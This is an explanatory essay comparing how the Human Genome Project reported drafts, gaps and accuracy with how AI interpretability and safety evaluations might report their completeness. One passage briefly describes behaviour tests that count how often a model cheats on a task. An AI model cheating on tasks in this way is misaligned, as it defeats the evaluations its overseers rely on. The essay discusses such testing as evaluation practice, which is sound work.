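# Working drafts of genomes as a model for reporting how much of an AI system has been interpreted or evaluated

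## What do "draft" and "complete" mean for a genome, and what would they mean for an AI system?

On 26 June 2000 the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded international effort to read the DNA sequence of a human being, announced that it had a "working draft". At the London press conference, Jane Rogers of the Sanger Centre, the British genome laboratory, told reporters that the project had covered 97 percent of the genome, sequenced 87 percent and brought 24 percent up to its standard of accuracy, with two or three years of work still to do (*Who has finished what?*, Genome Biology, 2000). A puzzled man from CNN asked why they hadn't waited until they had finished.

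Michael Dexter, director of the Wellcome Trust, the charity that funded the British share of the work, gave two reasons for announcing a draft. The project had always promised one by 2000, and people needed to start debating what the work meant. Genome Biology found the first reason somewhat lame and added another, that the project was racing Celera, a company that made its money from patents and licences and was about to publish its own draft. Francis Collins, who managed the project, gave a better reason in Washington the same day. He said scientists could already use the draft, though it was not "all finished and zipped up" (White House, 2000). Collins had spent about ten years hunting for the cystic fibrosis gene, and he thought one junior researcher with the new database could now do the same job in a couple of weeks.

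Companies and researchers who build artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar announcements about how much of a system they have understood or tested, before anyone has finished either job. Could they use what geneticists have since learned about labelling an unfinished sequence and measuring what is missing, or is an AI system too different from a genome?

### Sequencing and assembly

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. One full set of human chromosomes has about 3.1 billion bases; the genome in *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome from a Southern Han Chinese* has 3,099,707,698. No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end, so laboratories break the DNA into fragments and read those. The string of letters a machine produces from a fragment is called a read. Some machines produce reads of about a hundred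 bases, and others produce reads of more than a million.

A computer program then has to rebuild the original sequence. Taylor, Eizenga and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, compare the task to a jigsaw puzzle whose pieces fit together by matching letters. If one read is GATTAC and another is TTACCA, the last four letters of the first match the first four of the second, so the program treats them as overlapping and joins them into GATTACCA. It continues until no more reads fit or several fit equally well. Each unbroken stretch is called a contig, and the whole reconstruction is called an assembly.

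Repeated sequences make assembly hard. They make up large parts of the human genome, and a read from one of them may belong in any of several places. The assembly program may leave a gap there, which a curator can record. Or it may merge the reads from two nearly identical stretches and write the stretch only once, leaving out a piece of the genome without marking the omission. Taylor and colleagues describe errors of this kind in the human sequence that most laboratories still use.

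Large-scale sequencing has two phases, as Mardis, McPherson and colleagues explain in *What is Finished, and Why Does it Matter* (2002). In the first, machines collect reads at random and a program assembles them into small, mostly unordered contigs that cover between 80 percent and nearly all of the DNA. In the second, called finishing, people order and link the contigs, resolve disagreements between reads and check the result. Finishing is slow and expensive. A draft is the sequence a project publishes after the first phase, without waiting for the second. *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000), a press release from NHGRI, the American government's genome institute, defines a working draft as sequence for about 90 percent of the genome "with some gaps and ambiguities", and a finished sequence as one with no gaps and 99.99 percent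 accuracy.

Because the reads fall more or less at random, a laboratory has to read far more DNA than the genome contains. The average number of times it has read each base is the read depth. If reads fell perfectly at random, a depth of *d* would leave about e^(−*d*) of the bases unread. That is 37 percent at a depth of one, under 2 percent at four, and under 0.1 percent at seven. Real projects do worse. In June 2000 the Human Genome Project had a read depth of seven, but more than a tenth of the genome still had no assembled sequence, partly because the reads came from selected large fragments that did not yet cover the whole genome.

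Geneticists often call read depth "coverage", but NHGRI used the same word in the same release for the fragments "covering 97 percent" of the genome. Completeness depends on coverage in the second sense, the share of a stated total that someone has accounted for. *Cookbook for plant genome sequences* (Vieira Salgado de Oliveira, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) explains a depth of 40 as 40 reads per base on average. A genome sequenced to that depth can still have regions that no read reached.

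### Four meanings of "complete"

Someone who calls a genome complete might be making a claim about coverage, that all of it is there, which depends on what counts as the total. The Human Genome Project set out to sequence only the euchromatin, the less repetitive part where most genes lie, and left aside about 10 percent of the genome. Two decades later, *The complete sequence of a human genome* closed the remaining gaps but left out the Y chromosome. Both groups stated what they were counting, but a reader who sees the percentage without the total can't do much with it.

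Or the claim might be that the letters are right. Geneticists put accuracy on a logarithmic scale that Ewing and Green (1998), in *Base-Calling of Automated Sequencer Traces Using Phred. II. Error Probabilities*, introduced with their program Phred. If *p* is the estimated probability that a base is wrong, its Q score is

Q = −10 log₁₀(*p*)

so one error in 1,000 bases gives Q30, one in 10,000 gives Q40 and one in a million gives Q60. Q40 is the 99.99 percent of the finished standard. It sounds close to perfect, but a genome of 3.1 billion bases at Q40 holds about 310,000 errors (3.1 billion divided by 10,000). At Q60 it holds about 3,100.

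Estimating the probabilities accurately was harder than writing the formula. Ewing and Green used reads from DNA whose finished sequence they already had, so that they could count the mistakes. They required that among all bases given an error probability of 1 percent, about 1 percent should be wrong. A program can meet that requirement and still be of little use. Suppose a million bases contain 10,000 errors. A program that gives every base a 1 percent chance of error is correct on average, but it doesn't show where the errors are likely to be. A better program might identify the half that contains 9,000 of the errors, and give those bases an error probability of 1.8 percent and the other half 0.2 percent. This program also meets the requirement, and it helps a laboratory decide which bases to check again.

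A genome sequence can be very accurate and still have many gaps. At the White House, Craig Venter, the head of Celera, said that scientists had found less than one error per million bases in the company's fruit fly genome, which would be better than Q60. Mardis and colleagues counted about 1,600 gaps in the published version of that genome, or one for every 75,000 bases, compared with 15 to 20 gaps in the genome of thale cress, a small weed with a genome of similar size. Venter's figure may well have been correct, but it applied only to the bases present in the sequence.

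An assembly could also contain every base, each of them correct, and still have whole sections in the wrong place or back to front. The public project guarded against this by first working out where each large fragment belonged, while Celera skipped that step and left the ordering to a computer. Mardis and colleagues report that in parts of one rice chromosome, up to 30 percent of the initial assemblies conflicted with other evidence about the same DNA. Thrash, Hoffmann and Perkins (2020), in *Toward a more holistic method of genome assembly assessment*, examined 797 vertebrate assemblies and used the share of genes that appeared twice when they should occur once as a sign of incorrect assembly. That share had practically no correlation with the length of the unbroken stretches, or contigs. The evidence is indirect, since a duplicate gene is not the same as a misplaced one, but it suggests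 that long contigs do not guarantee a correct assembly.

Whether a draft is good enough depends on its use. It is usually enough for someone looking for a single gene, because most genes are in it somewhere and a competent experimenter can piece together the fragments. Mardis and colleagues point out that a draft is not enough to establish which genes an organism *lacks*. A gene missing from the draft may be absent from the organism, or it may lie in a gap in the sequence.

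The last meaning, and the one most people care about, is knowing what the sequence does. In 2000 nobody claimed the genome was complete in this sense. In remarks collected in Genome Biology's *Who said what?* (2000), David Bentley of the Sanger Centre called understanding the sequence a far greater problem than producing it. Asked how long biology would need to make sense of the data, John Sulston, the centre's director, said "we're talking about the whole of biology for the next century". Even the number of genes was unclear. Venter spoke that day of 50,000 or so. The count still depends on what one calls a gene when every letter is in place. *The first gapless, reference-quality, fully annotated genome from a Southern Han Chinese* reports 20,003 genes that code for proteins, and 60,708 if one includes every putative gene.

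### Interpreting and evaluating an AI system

The AI systems discussed here are neural networks. A network is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the network performs its task well. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. A language model answers a question by doing arithmetic on it through many layers, and the intermediate numbers are called activations. Interpreting the network means working out what the activations stand for and how they lead to the answer.

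Sharkey and colleagues divide one main approach, reverse engineering, into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and test the proposal. The first step is hard because the obvious parts, the individual neurons (the smallest computing units), often respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns in the activations that they take to stand for a concept, such as a particular city or a mistake in a piece of code. They commonly find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first one's activity as a combination of a few features. Researchers score it partly by how much of the original activity the reconstruction loses.

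A circuit is a set of connected parts of the network that researchers say carries out a particular task. Circuits can work in odd ways. For example, one small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where five hours after nine is two. A person would add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, which breaks things down into waves. Researchers worked this out only after the network had learned to do it.

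A safety evaluation tests whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, and it doesn't require examining the model's internals. A capability test measures what the model can do. Testers might give it a program with a security flaw and see whether it can exploit the flaw. The result depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to get the model's best performance, so a failure may mean that the model is weak or that the testers didn't try hard enough. A behaviour test measures what the model tends to do. Testers might give it a task on which it could cheat, run the task a thousand times and count how often it cheats. The company then describes its tests and their results in a system card, a report it publishes with the model.

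Outsiders reading a system card are in much the same position as biologists were in 2002. Mardis and colleagues complained then that few people produced sequences and very many used them, so most users had a poor idea of how good the data were. They also complained that the field had no agreed terms for degrees of completeness. The reassuring sentences in a system card also tend to be claims that something is absent, such as "The model cannot do this", and a draft supports that kind of claim worst.

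The table below restates the four meanings of "complete" as questions about AI systems. Some of these questions may have no good answer.

| | Genome | Interpreting a network | Evaluating a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is present? | What share of the stated total does the assembly contain? | What share of the network's computation do the known features and circuits account for? | What share of the harmful abilities and behaviours that matter did the testers look for? |
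| How accurate is it? | How often is a base wrong? | How often is the description of a feature wrong? | How far would the result move with better elicitation or a second run? |
| Is it in the right order? | Do the contigs sit in the right place and direction? | Do the features act on one another as the proposed circuit requires? | Do results on separate short tests add up to a correct picture of long, mixed tasks? |
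| What does it do? | What do the genes and the rest of the sequence do in the body? | Can researchers use the account to predict what the network will do with new inputs? | Do the results predict what the model does once people are using it? |

The middle column takes the total to be the computation that researchers are trying to explain, rather than the network's parameters. The list of parameters is the most literal counterpart of a DNA sequence, but the developer already has that list, with no gaps, no errors and everything in order. If the parameters were the total, every network would be complete on the day its training ended, and the first three rows would have nothing to measure. Interpretability would then begin at the fourth row, with the work that Sulston expected to take a century.

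The difficulty in evaluating an AI system is finding a total to measure progress against. Botanists can look up how much DNA a plant's cell nuclei contain, in picograms, and Vieira Salgado de Oliveira and colleagues use that figure to estimate the genome's length before sequencing it. Nobody has a similar way to estimate how many harmful things a model could do.

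## What did the Human Genome Project claim in 2000, 2003 and 2004?

The Human Genome Project had two totals to measure its progress against, the whole genome and the euchromatin, and it did not always make clear which one a percentage referred to.

The project announced a working draft in June 2000, the completion of the sequence in April 2003, and a scientific account of the finished sequence in October 2004. The table gives the main figures from the press releases. The first column comes from the June 2000 release in which NHGRI defined the working draft, and the others come from NHGRI's *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003) and *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Describes Finished Human Genome Sequence* (2004).

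| | June 2000 | April 2003 | October 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Working draft" | Finished, "essentially complete" | Finished |
| Share sequenced | About 85 percent of the genome | About 99 percent of the gene-containing regions | More than 99 percent of the euchromatin |
| Gaps | No count | Fewer than 400 | 341 |
| Accuracy | 99.9 percent | 99.99 percent | 99.999 percent |
| Unbroken stretch around an average base | 200,000 bases | 27.3 million bases | 38.5 million bases |

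NHGRI said in 2003 that the working draft had contained about 150,000 gaps, so the laboratories had closed all but a few hundred in under three years.

The bottom row is odd because in 2003 NHGRI gave the figure for the working draft as 81,900 bases, not 200,000. The project had probably switched from a mean to something closer to a median, since the draft itself had not shrunk. By February 2001 it was reporting the length for which half of all bases lie in stretches at least that long, because a few very long finished pieces inflate the mean. The change was sensible, but it made the later improvement look bigger. NHGRI reported a 334-fold gain in 2003, which would have been about 137-fold against the original 200,000.

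### Percentages of what?

In its June 2000 release, NHGRI reported fragments covering 97 percent of "the human genome". More than a dozen paragraphs later, it mentioned the restriction to the euchromatin, which leaves out about 10 percent of the DNA. The 97 percent must be a share of the euchromatin, since fragments that miss 10 percent of the genome cannot cover 97 percent of it. In February 2001 the project did describe its map as covering more than 96 percent of the euchromatin. The fragments therefore covered about 87 percent of all human DNA. The 85 percent that had been sequenced would be 76 or 77 percent of all human DNA, if it was also a share of the euchromatin.

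Nobody hid the restriction. Mardis and colleagues recall that when geneticists first discussed sequencing the human genome, no one planned to include the centromeres, the repetitive regions where a chromosome's arms meet. But a journalist who read only the first few paragraphs of the release would have gotten the wrong total.

How complete the project's 2004 sequence was depended on the total it was measured against. Its 2.85 billion bases made up 99 percent of the euchromatin, which had about 2.88 billion, but 93 percent of the whole genome, which had about 3.08 billion. The number of gaps was also a poor guide to how much was missing. Of the 341 gaps, 308 were in the euchromatin and held about 28 million bases. The other 33 were in highly repetitive DNA and held about 198 million, almost nine-tenths of the missing sequence.

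Sources also disagree about how much of the genome the June 2000 draft contained. *Public Consortium Launches Final Phase of Human Genome Sequencing* (2000), from the Sanger Institute (then the Sanger Centre), already put the figure at 85 percent on 8 May, seven weeks before the ceremony. NHGRI gave the same figure on 26 June. Collins told the White House audience that the map included 97 percent of the genome and that "we have sequenced 85 percent of this", which, taken literally, is 82 percent of the whole genome. In London, Jane Rogers gave 87 percent, according to Walgate's *Public or private?*. At the end of the year The NIH Catalyst (2000), a newsletter of the American National Institutes of Health, gave a range of 85 to 90 percent. In 2003 NHGRI said the draft had covered 90 percent of the gene-containing part of the genome, and *2000*, a page of NHGRI's online timeline, puts the figure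 at "more than 90 percent".

The reported finished share of the draft also rose in retrospect, from 24 percent in the June 2000 release to 28 percent in the 2003 one. The later figures seem to describe the version the project published in February 2001, which used data up to October 2000. By then the project had finished 835 million bases, which is 26 percent of a genome of 3.2 billion bases, the estimate at the time, and 29 percent of a euchromatin of 2.9 billion. A few more months of work and a different total could therefore explain the difference.

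### How "finished" came to allow gaps

The standard for finished sequence comes from a 1997 meeting of geneticists in Bermuda. According to the summary in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Bermuda-Quality Sequence*, the delegates wanted only two labels, "finished" and "unfinished". Most sequence should have no more than one error in 10,000 bases. The long-term goal was no gaps, though the delegates accepted that this was "not yet routine". A laboratory that left a gap had to give its size and explain why it had not been closed. The delegates also suggested a database of all the gaps in "finished" sequence (their quotation marks). Laboratories had to state how close any unfinished sequence was to completion.

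NHGRI's June 2000 definition was stricter as written because it allowed no gaps. But in the same release, NHGRI cited chromosomes 21 and 22 as examples of finished work, and their published sequences had 5 and 11 gaps, respectively.

In September 2001 the official goal was still a sequence with no gaps, but NHGRI's *Standard Finishing Practices and Annotation of Problem Regions* (2001) records a disagreement among the laboratories about exceptions. Some people insisted that a sequence with a gap should keep its lower grade, unless the gap lay in a run of repeats. Some laboratories filled a gap of known size with a string of Ns, the letter for an unknown base. Others joined the two ends and added a note, which meant that anyone who missed the note would see continuous sequence.

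NHGRI's April 2003 announcement had the subheading "All Goals Achieved" and described "finished" as "a technical term". The accuracy standard was the same, but a finished sequence could now have gaps in regions that nobody could reliably resolve "with current technology".

The project somewhat relaxed its definition of "finished", from a sequence with no gaps to one with only the gaps that current technology couldn't close. The Bermuda delegates had foreseen this problem, and the project exceeded its own minimum of 95 percent of the euchromatin. NHGRI included the new definition, the percentage and the number of gaps in its release. Still, anyone who remembered the definition of June 2000 would take "All Goals Achieved" to mean that there were no gaps. A standard that exempts whatever current technology can't do is also easier to meet when the technology is worse. Biologists learned much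 more from the 99 percent figure than from the word "finished". An AI company that called its safety testing complete "as far as current methods allow" would be using the same kind of standard, but without a figure for how much the testing covered.

In October 2004 the project supported its figures with tests. An independent group had collected new data for a random sample of about 34 million bases, reassembled it, and found 1.1 small errors per 100,000 bases. To check for missing sequence, the project searched for 17,458 known genes. It found 99.74 percent of them virtually complete, and nearly all the genes that were entirely missing belonged in a recorded gap. This test favored the project because the laboratories had made special efforts to recover missing genes. A second search, using random pieces of DNA, also put the missing share of the euchromatin at under 1 percent. The omissions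 these tests could detect were therefore mostly known gaps.

NHGRI noted that "finished" did not mean perfect, but its press release overstated the sequence's accuracy a little. NHGRI reported one wrong base per 100,000, which suggests about 28,500 wrong bases in total. However, the project had counted error events, and a single event could be the loss of thousands of bases. The project estimated that its sequence still had perhaps 50 to 100 mistaken deletions averaging about 5,000 bases each, which alone would come to between 250,000 and 500,000 missing bases.

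### What each audience heard

At the White House in June 2000, President Clinton announced "the completion of the first survey of the entire human genome" and said that researchers had revealed "nearly all 3 billion letters". Tony Blair, the British prime minister, said by satellite from London that the work of identifying the units of DNA and piecing them together was "all but complete". Collins then gave the percentages. The White House's written announcement, *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000), included no percentages and no mention of gaps, though it stated that scientists still had to decipher most of the genes and their functions. The next day, the journal *Genome Biology* reported on two first drafts under the headline *We're finished!* (2000). The Sanger Institute, which had done much of the British work, was more modest. In *The first draft of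 the Book of Humankind has been read*, it called the draft the "end of the beginning" and expected to spend at least two more years filling gaps.

People who downloaded the sequence got a much franker account. Jim Kent, a graduate student at the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC), had written the program that assembled the draft from about 400,000 pieces. UCSC (2000) announced on 26 June that the draft covered 85 percent of the genome and was 99.9 percent accurate. UCSC then listed the draft's problems on a web page for users, *Human Genome Project Working Draft Caveats*.

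For versions before September 2000, including the June one, UCSC's best guess was that about 75 percent of the pieces pointed in the right direction, when chance alone would give 50 percent. If the guess was right, about 100,000 pieces were backwards. From October, the estimate for order and direction was about 85 percent, but it varied a great deal from region to region. About 3 percent of the sequence was artificial duplication, DNA that appeared twice because the program had missed an overlap. Some contamination from other species remained, and UCSC did not know how much. It believed that few of the joins between pieces were wrong, "but there are no independent tests of this yet".

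The 99.9 percent figure covered only the accuracy of single letters, so it did not reflect any of these faults. Even for single letters, it was less impressive than it sounded. Clinton said at the same ceremony that all human beings are more than 99.9 percent the same, so errors in the draft were, on average, about as common as the genetic differences between two people. A researcher looking for such differences could easily mistake one for the other. The errors were concentrated in a small part of the draft, though, and about 91 percent of the unfinished sequence had an estimated error rate below one in 10,000. By 2004 errors were 20 to 100 times rarer than the differences between people, which is why the extra accuracy mattered.

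The project reported some of the missing tests in February 2001, when it published its draft in a scientific journal. It compared 83 million bases of the draft with finished sequence of the same DNA and found 8.6 possible misassemblies per million bases, about half of them minor. The comparison was possible only because laboratories had already finished parts of the genome.

To estimate coverage, the project searched the draft for 5,615 random reads and found 4,924 of them, or 88 percent. This method can estimate how much sequence is missing without anyone knowing what that sequence is. But it needs a random sample of the whole genome, and this sample was imperfect because the project had to set aside reads that were mostly repeats. If the missing part was unusually repetitive, the project would have underestimated its share.

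The politicians were vague again in April 2003. NHGRI's release mentioned the gaps in the sequence, but *Joint Proclamation by the Heads of Government Six Countries* (Chirac, Bush and colleagues, 2003) left them out. It announced "the essential sequence of three billion base pairs" and the decoding of "all the chapters" of the instruction book of human life. NHGRI's phrase, "essentially complete", at least implies that something is missing, while "the essential sequence" suggests that whatever is missing doesn't matter. The American broadcaster CBS News quoted "essentially complete" in its report but left "essentially" out of the headline, *Genome Map Completed*.

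### The race with Celera

In 1995 the public project considered publishing a draft before the finished sequence, but decided it was too early. It changed its mind largely because of Celera. *The Common Thread* (Sulston, 2002) describes the meeting in Houston in February 1999 where the five largest centres chose the new plan. They had finished about 15 percent of the genome and could expect to finish about half by the end of 2000 if they carried on as before. Robert Waterston, who ran the centre in St. Louis, was afraid of abandoning a method that worked. Collins and Sulston wanted a draft of nearly the whole genome. Sulston argued that biologists could use unfinished sequence, as they had with the worm genome, and that nobody could patent the sequence once it was public. The project's leaders also had a political reason, since they expected Celera to declare the genome "complete" within little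 more than a year and some members of Congress wanted to shut the public effort down. So the public funders decided to release the sequence faster, "though initially at a lower standard of accuracy and completeness", in Sulston's words.

The ceremony came only four days after Kent's program first ran successfully, and Sulston calls the event "dishonest to the extent that both sides had had to modify their definitions". The 90 percent in the public project's goal referred to the fragments, which could have gaps of their own, so the project could claim success with rather less than 90 percent of the actual sequence.

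Celera went further than the public project, with Venter saying that the company's assembly of about 3.12 billion bases spanned more than 99.9 percent of the human genome, according to Science News' *Human Genome Work Reaches Milestone*. At the White House briefing he said that Celera had "independently sequenced the genome". Only subscribers could see Celera's data, whereas the public project put its data online every 24 hours, so anyone could check its percentages.

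Celera published *The sequence of the human genome* (2001) the following February. It reported 2.91 billion bases, down from the 3.12 billion claimed in June, and this total covered only the euchromatin. It also reported that Celera had combined its own reads, which covered the genome about five times, with data from the public project. Both choices were reasonable, but outsiders could hardly judge the June claims until Celera had to describe the work in a journal.

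Mardis and colleagues complained in 2002 that Celera's human paper and the earlier fruit fly paper had not clearly described their sequences as drafts. The public project's human paper and two papers on rice had done so. By their measure, Celera's human sequence was in the same class as the public draft, since both came in contigs of thousands to tens of thousands of bases. The contigs of the worm and thale cress genomes ran from hundreds of thousands to millions of bases.

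They thought that leaving out the word "draft" led users to underestimate the limitations of the data and could weaken the drive to finish the sequence, presumably because people are reluctant to pay to finish something they believe is finished. Three of the five authors worked at the St. Louis centre, which competed with Celera, so they weren't neutral, and neither was Sulston. But they took their numbers from the original papers, including Celera's own.

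### Was it right to publish a draft?

The choice in 1999 was between about half the genome in finished form and most of it in rough form. The draft was clearly more useful for someone looking for a gene whose location was unknown, because it gave them close to a nine in ten chance of finding at least part of the gene, compared with about one in two. UCSC reported that 95 percent of the diseases with a known gene involved genes already located in the draft. Collins said that researchers using the public data had identified more than a dozen disease genes in the past year. In July 2000 UCSC Currents, the university's newspaper, described the draft as already extremely useful despite its gaps. Finishing the sequence then took about as much time and money as producing the draft had, so holding the draft back until the last tenth was done would have kept researchers waiting a long time.

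This is a strong argument for releasing the data but a weaker one for the ceremony, because the data were already going online every day and biologists could find them without an announcement from two heads of government.

The "usable" draft still had errors in many genes. In 2004 the project checked its new catalogue of human genes against the old draft and found at least one error in 58 percent of the transcripts (a transcript is the working copy that a cell makes of a gene). In 39 percent a piece was missing or out of order, and in 19 percent there were only wrong letters. Repairing a single gene was manageable, but repairing all of them separately would have been a poor use of money, as Mardis and colleagues pointed out for the 25,000 genes of thale cress. The draft also made the gene count too high. The estimate fell from between 30,000 and 35,000 in 2001 to between 20,000 and 25,000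 in 2004, mainly because the project had counted separate pieces of the same gene as different genes more often than it realised.

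## What was in the gaps, and what did they cost users of the sequence?

The draft that the Human Genome Project published in 2001 lacked about a tenth of the euchromatin. The gaps were not randomly distributed, so they were more likely to affect some genes than others, and more reads could not quickly fill them all.

The formula e^(−*d*) for the share of unread bases assumes that a read is equally likely to land anywhere. If a laboratory collects *N* reads of *L* bases each from a genome of *G* bases, the read depth is *d* = *NL*/*G*. One read misses a particular base with probability 1 − *L*/*G*. All *N* reads miss it with probability (1 − *L*/*G*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*d*) for a large genome. At the draft's depth of seven, chance would leave 0.09 percent of the euchromatin unread, or about 2.6 million bases. The draft lacked roughly a hundred times as much. Chance alone would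 leave a tenth of the bases unread at a depth of about 2.3.

The large fragments that the project had yet to sequence explain only some of the shortfall, and the other causes were harder to fix. One was that reads do not fall quite at random. *A complete diploid human genome benchmark for personalized genomics* (Hansen, Dwarshuis and colleagues, 2025) compared four current sequencing methods and found that all of them spread their reads less evenly than chance would and struggled where the DNA is very rich in G and C. The Human Genome Project also had to copy its fragments inside bacteria before reading them, and repetitive DNA often did not survive this step. Because the fragments came from several people, the two sides of a gap sometimes came from people whose DNA is arranged differently at that spot, so no sequence could join them.

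Repeats cause problems in assembly even when a laboratory has read them many times. Denton, Lugo-Martinez and colleagues (2014), in *Extensive Error in the Number of Genes Inferred from Draft Genome Assemblies*, compared several assemblies of the chicken genome. One used short reads at a depth of 82, at which the formula predicts no unread bases, but it contained 75 percent of a standard set of core genes in full. An assembly with longer reads but less than a quarter of that depth contained 81 percent.

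### What the complete genome added

The gaps were not filled until 2022, when the Telomere-to-Telomere (T2T) Consortium, named after the telomeres at the ends of each chromosome, published *The complete sequence of a human genome*. Its assembly, T2T-CHM13, came from a line of cells that carries two nearly identical copies of the father's chromosomes and none of the mother's, so the consortium did not have to tell two parental versions apart. The consortium combined two kinds of read. Reads of about 20,000 bases, with one error in 1,000, could distinguish repeats that were almost the same. Less accurate reads of more than 100,000 bases could span a whole repeat.

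Most laboratories use GRCh38, a reference sequence that descends from the Human Genome Project. The new assembly added nearly 200 million bases to it, about 8 percent of the genome, including every centromere and the entire short arms of five chromosomes. According to *Recent insights into crosstalk between genetic parasites and their host genome*, repeats make up 92.4 percent of the sequence that has no counterpart in GRCh38, compared with 53.9 percent of the whole genome.

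The new sequence, 8 percent of the genome, held 1,956 predicted genes, but only 99 of them were predicted to code for proteins. Those 99 are half a percent of all protein-coding genes, so the Human Genome Project had been right that nearly all of these genes lay in the part it chose to sequence. But the centromeres, which cells need in order to divide, and the genes for ribosomal RNA, which cells need to make proteins, lay largely in the gaps.

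Even T2T-CHM13 contains some guesswork. On three chromosomes, the ribosomal genes repeat in long rows of near-identical copies, and the reads were too short to show the order of the copies. The consortium estimated the number of copies of each type, arranged them in blocks, and told users to treat the result as a model.

### How a gap spoils the sequence around it

Most laboratories analyse a patient's genome by comparing it with the reference rather than assembling it from scratch. A program places each of the patient's reads where it fits best on the reference and lists the positions where the two differ. Doctors look among these differences, called variants, for the cause of a disease. Researchers have sequenced more than a million human genomes and analysed nearly all of them in this way.

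A read from a region that the reference lacks has no correct place to align. If a gene has a near-copy elsewhere in the genome and the reference contains only the gene, reads from the near-copy align to the gene. Wherever the two sequences differ, about half the reads differ from the reference, as they would if the patient had inherited one letter from the mother and another from the father. The program then reports a variant that the patient does not have. The gene *FRG1* has 23 near-copies in T2T-CHM13, but GRCh38 includes only nine of them. Reads from several of the missing near-copies align to a single one that GRCh38 includes, producing many false variants there.

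Real mutations can disappear for the same reason. *PanCancer analysis of somatic mutations in repetitive regions* reports that, across 57 samples of mantle cell lymphoma, a blood cancer, the most frequently mutated gene was *U2*. Nobody had previously identified it as mutated in cancer. The reference that cancer researchers were using, GRCh37, lacks the cluster of *U2* copies, so most reads from those copies had been aligned to a defunct gene, 97 percent identical to *U2*, on another chromosome.

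*A complete reference genome improves analysis of human genetic variation* (Aganezov, Yan and colleagues, 2022) measured the overall damage by reanalysing the genomes of 3,202 people. Switching from GRCh38 to T2T-CHM13 removed tens of thousands of false variants per person. In 269 difficult, medically important genes, checked in one man's genome, the number of false variants fell by up to a factor of 12. The improvement across the whole genome was smaller. In 602 families, the median number of variants that broke the rules of inheritance, such as a DNA letter that a child has and neither parent does, fell by about a sixth, from 8,879 to 7,484. This check is useful because it doesn't require knowing in advance which variants are real.

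GRCh38 also had errors that were not marked as gaps. In some places it merged near-identical stretches into one, and in others it duplicated a stretch that occurs only once. Aganezov and colleagues tested how well short reads identified variants in these places, using accurate long reads from the same people as the correct answer. Precision is the share of reported variants that are correct, and recall is the share of true variants that a method reports.

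| Error in GRCh38 | Precision, GRCh38 | Precision, T2T-CHM13 | Recall, GRCh38 | Recall, T2T-CHM13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical stretches merged into one | 64.3–67.3% | 98.1–99.7% | 21.5–25.4% | 20.1–28.3% |
| One stretch present twice | 76.5–95.8% | 98.5–99.3% | 1.1–1.8% | 57.4–68.3% |

About a third of the variants reported in the merged stretches were false. In the duplicated stretches, short reads missed more than 98 percent of the real variants, because the program could not determine which of two places a read came from, and one of those places does not exist in people.

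One of the genes that GRCh38 duplicated was *KCNE1*, which doctors examine in patients with long QT syndrome, a disorder of heart rhythm. The second copy, *KCNE1B*, is on the other arm of the same chromosome, and some researchers worried that it was confusing the genetics of the disease. Diñeiro, Cifuentes and colleagues (2019), in *Sequencing results from multiple individuals of different ethnicities*, argued that the second gene was not real. At a position where the two supposed genes differ, the share of reads with the variant letter was zero, a half or one in all 58 of their patients, as expected if each person has two copies of one gene. If the second gene were real, each person would have four copies, and some patients should have shown a quarter or three quarters. Aganezov and colleagues later checked 266 genomes, and all were consistent with a single gene.

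The previous version of the reference, GRCh37, did not have this error. *Failure to Detect Mutations in U2AF1* (Miller, Walker and colleagues, 2022) likewise attributes missed mutations in another gene to changes in GRCh38. The update improved the reference overall but made it worse for these genes, and a laboratory that upgraded had no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

GRCh38 had 151 million bases of unknown sequence and only about 9 million in merged or duplicated stretches. Yet those 9 million affected 70 protein-coding genes, and a user looking at one of those genes would have seen ordinary, continuous sequence. Aganezov and colleagues found 622 genes of medical interest where T2T-CHM13 appears to correct an error or replace a rare variant. Only 116 of these were in regions that the reference's curators had already flagged as wrong.

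Flagging an error did not always help either, because a list of known gaps and errors protects users only if their software takes it into account. The curators have issued 164 patches that correct the main sequence (Folland, Monahan and colleagues, 2026, *Rare disease genomics in an era of human pangenomics*), but Aganezov and colleagues note that few studies use them.

### Wrong gene counts

Drafts also mislead people who count genes, and Denton and colleagues measured the error. They grouped the genes in each chicken assembly into families of similar genes and compared the size of each family with its size in the best assembly available. In each of the four drafts, at least 40 percent of the families had the wrong number of genes. For the chimpanzee, they compared an early published version with a later one, and 26 percent of the families differed in size. The early version had almost 1,800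 genes too many.

The main cause was that pieces of one gene were counted as separate genes, an error that had also inflated the early human gene count. It accounted for 1,279 of the 1,693 chimpanzee gene families in which Denton and colleagues could explain the extra gene. In the rest, the assembly program had treated the mother's and father's versions of one gene as two genes.

They tested the explanation on the fruit fly, whose genome sequence was nearly complete. They cut the sequence at random into more and more pieces without removing any of it. With 707 pieces, one gene-finding program counted 22,679 genes, and with 17,941 pieces it counted 32,025. They then used RNA transcripts to see which fragments belonged together, and the count fell back to about 20,000.

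The 40 percent measures only disagreement between assemblies, since the best chicken assembly was also a draft. In the chimpanzee comparison, the gene-finding methods had improved along with the sequence, so the assembly can't explain all of the difference. The fruit fly experiment has neither problem, because it changed only the number of cuts.

Drafts can contain genes from the wrong species too. The first human draft seemed to have 223 genes that our ancestors had acquired from bacteria, but many of them were probably bacterial DNA that had contaminated the samples. *Limitations of the rhesus macaque draft genome assembly and annotation* notes that the quality figures published with a genome describe it as a whole and reveal little about any particular gene.

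### A benchmark without the hard parts

Laboratories test their methods for finding variants on a genome whose variants are already known. The most popular one belongs to a man known as HG002, whose parents' genomes are also available. The Genome in a Bottle Consortium, in which the American standards institute NIST takes part, published a list of his variants. A laboratory can sequence his DNA, make its own list and compare the two. The usual score combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

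F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A perfect method scores 1, and the best ones now score close to 0.999. Hansen and colleagues describe this as "appearing to leave little room for improvement".

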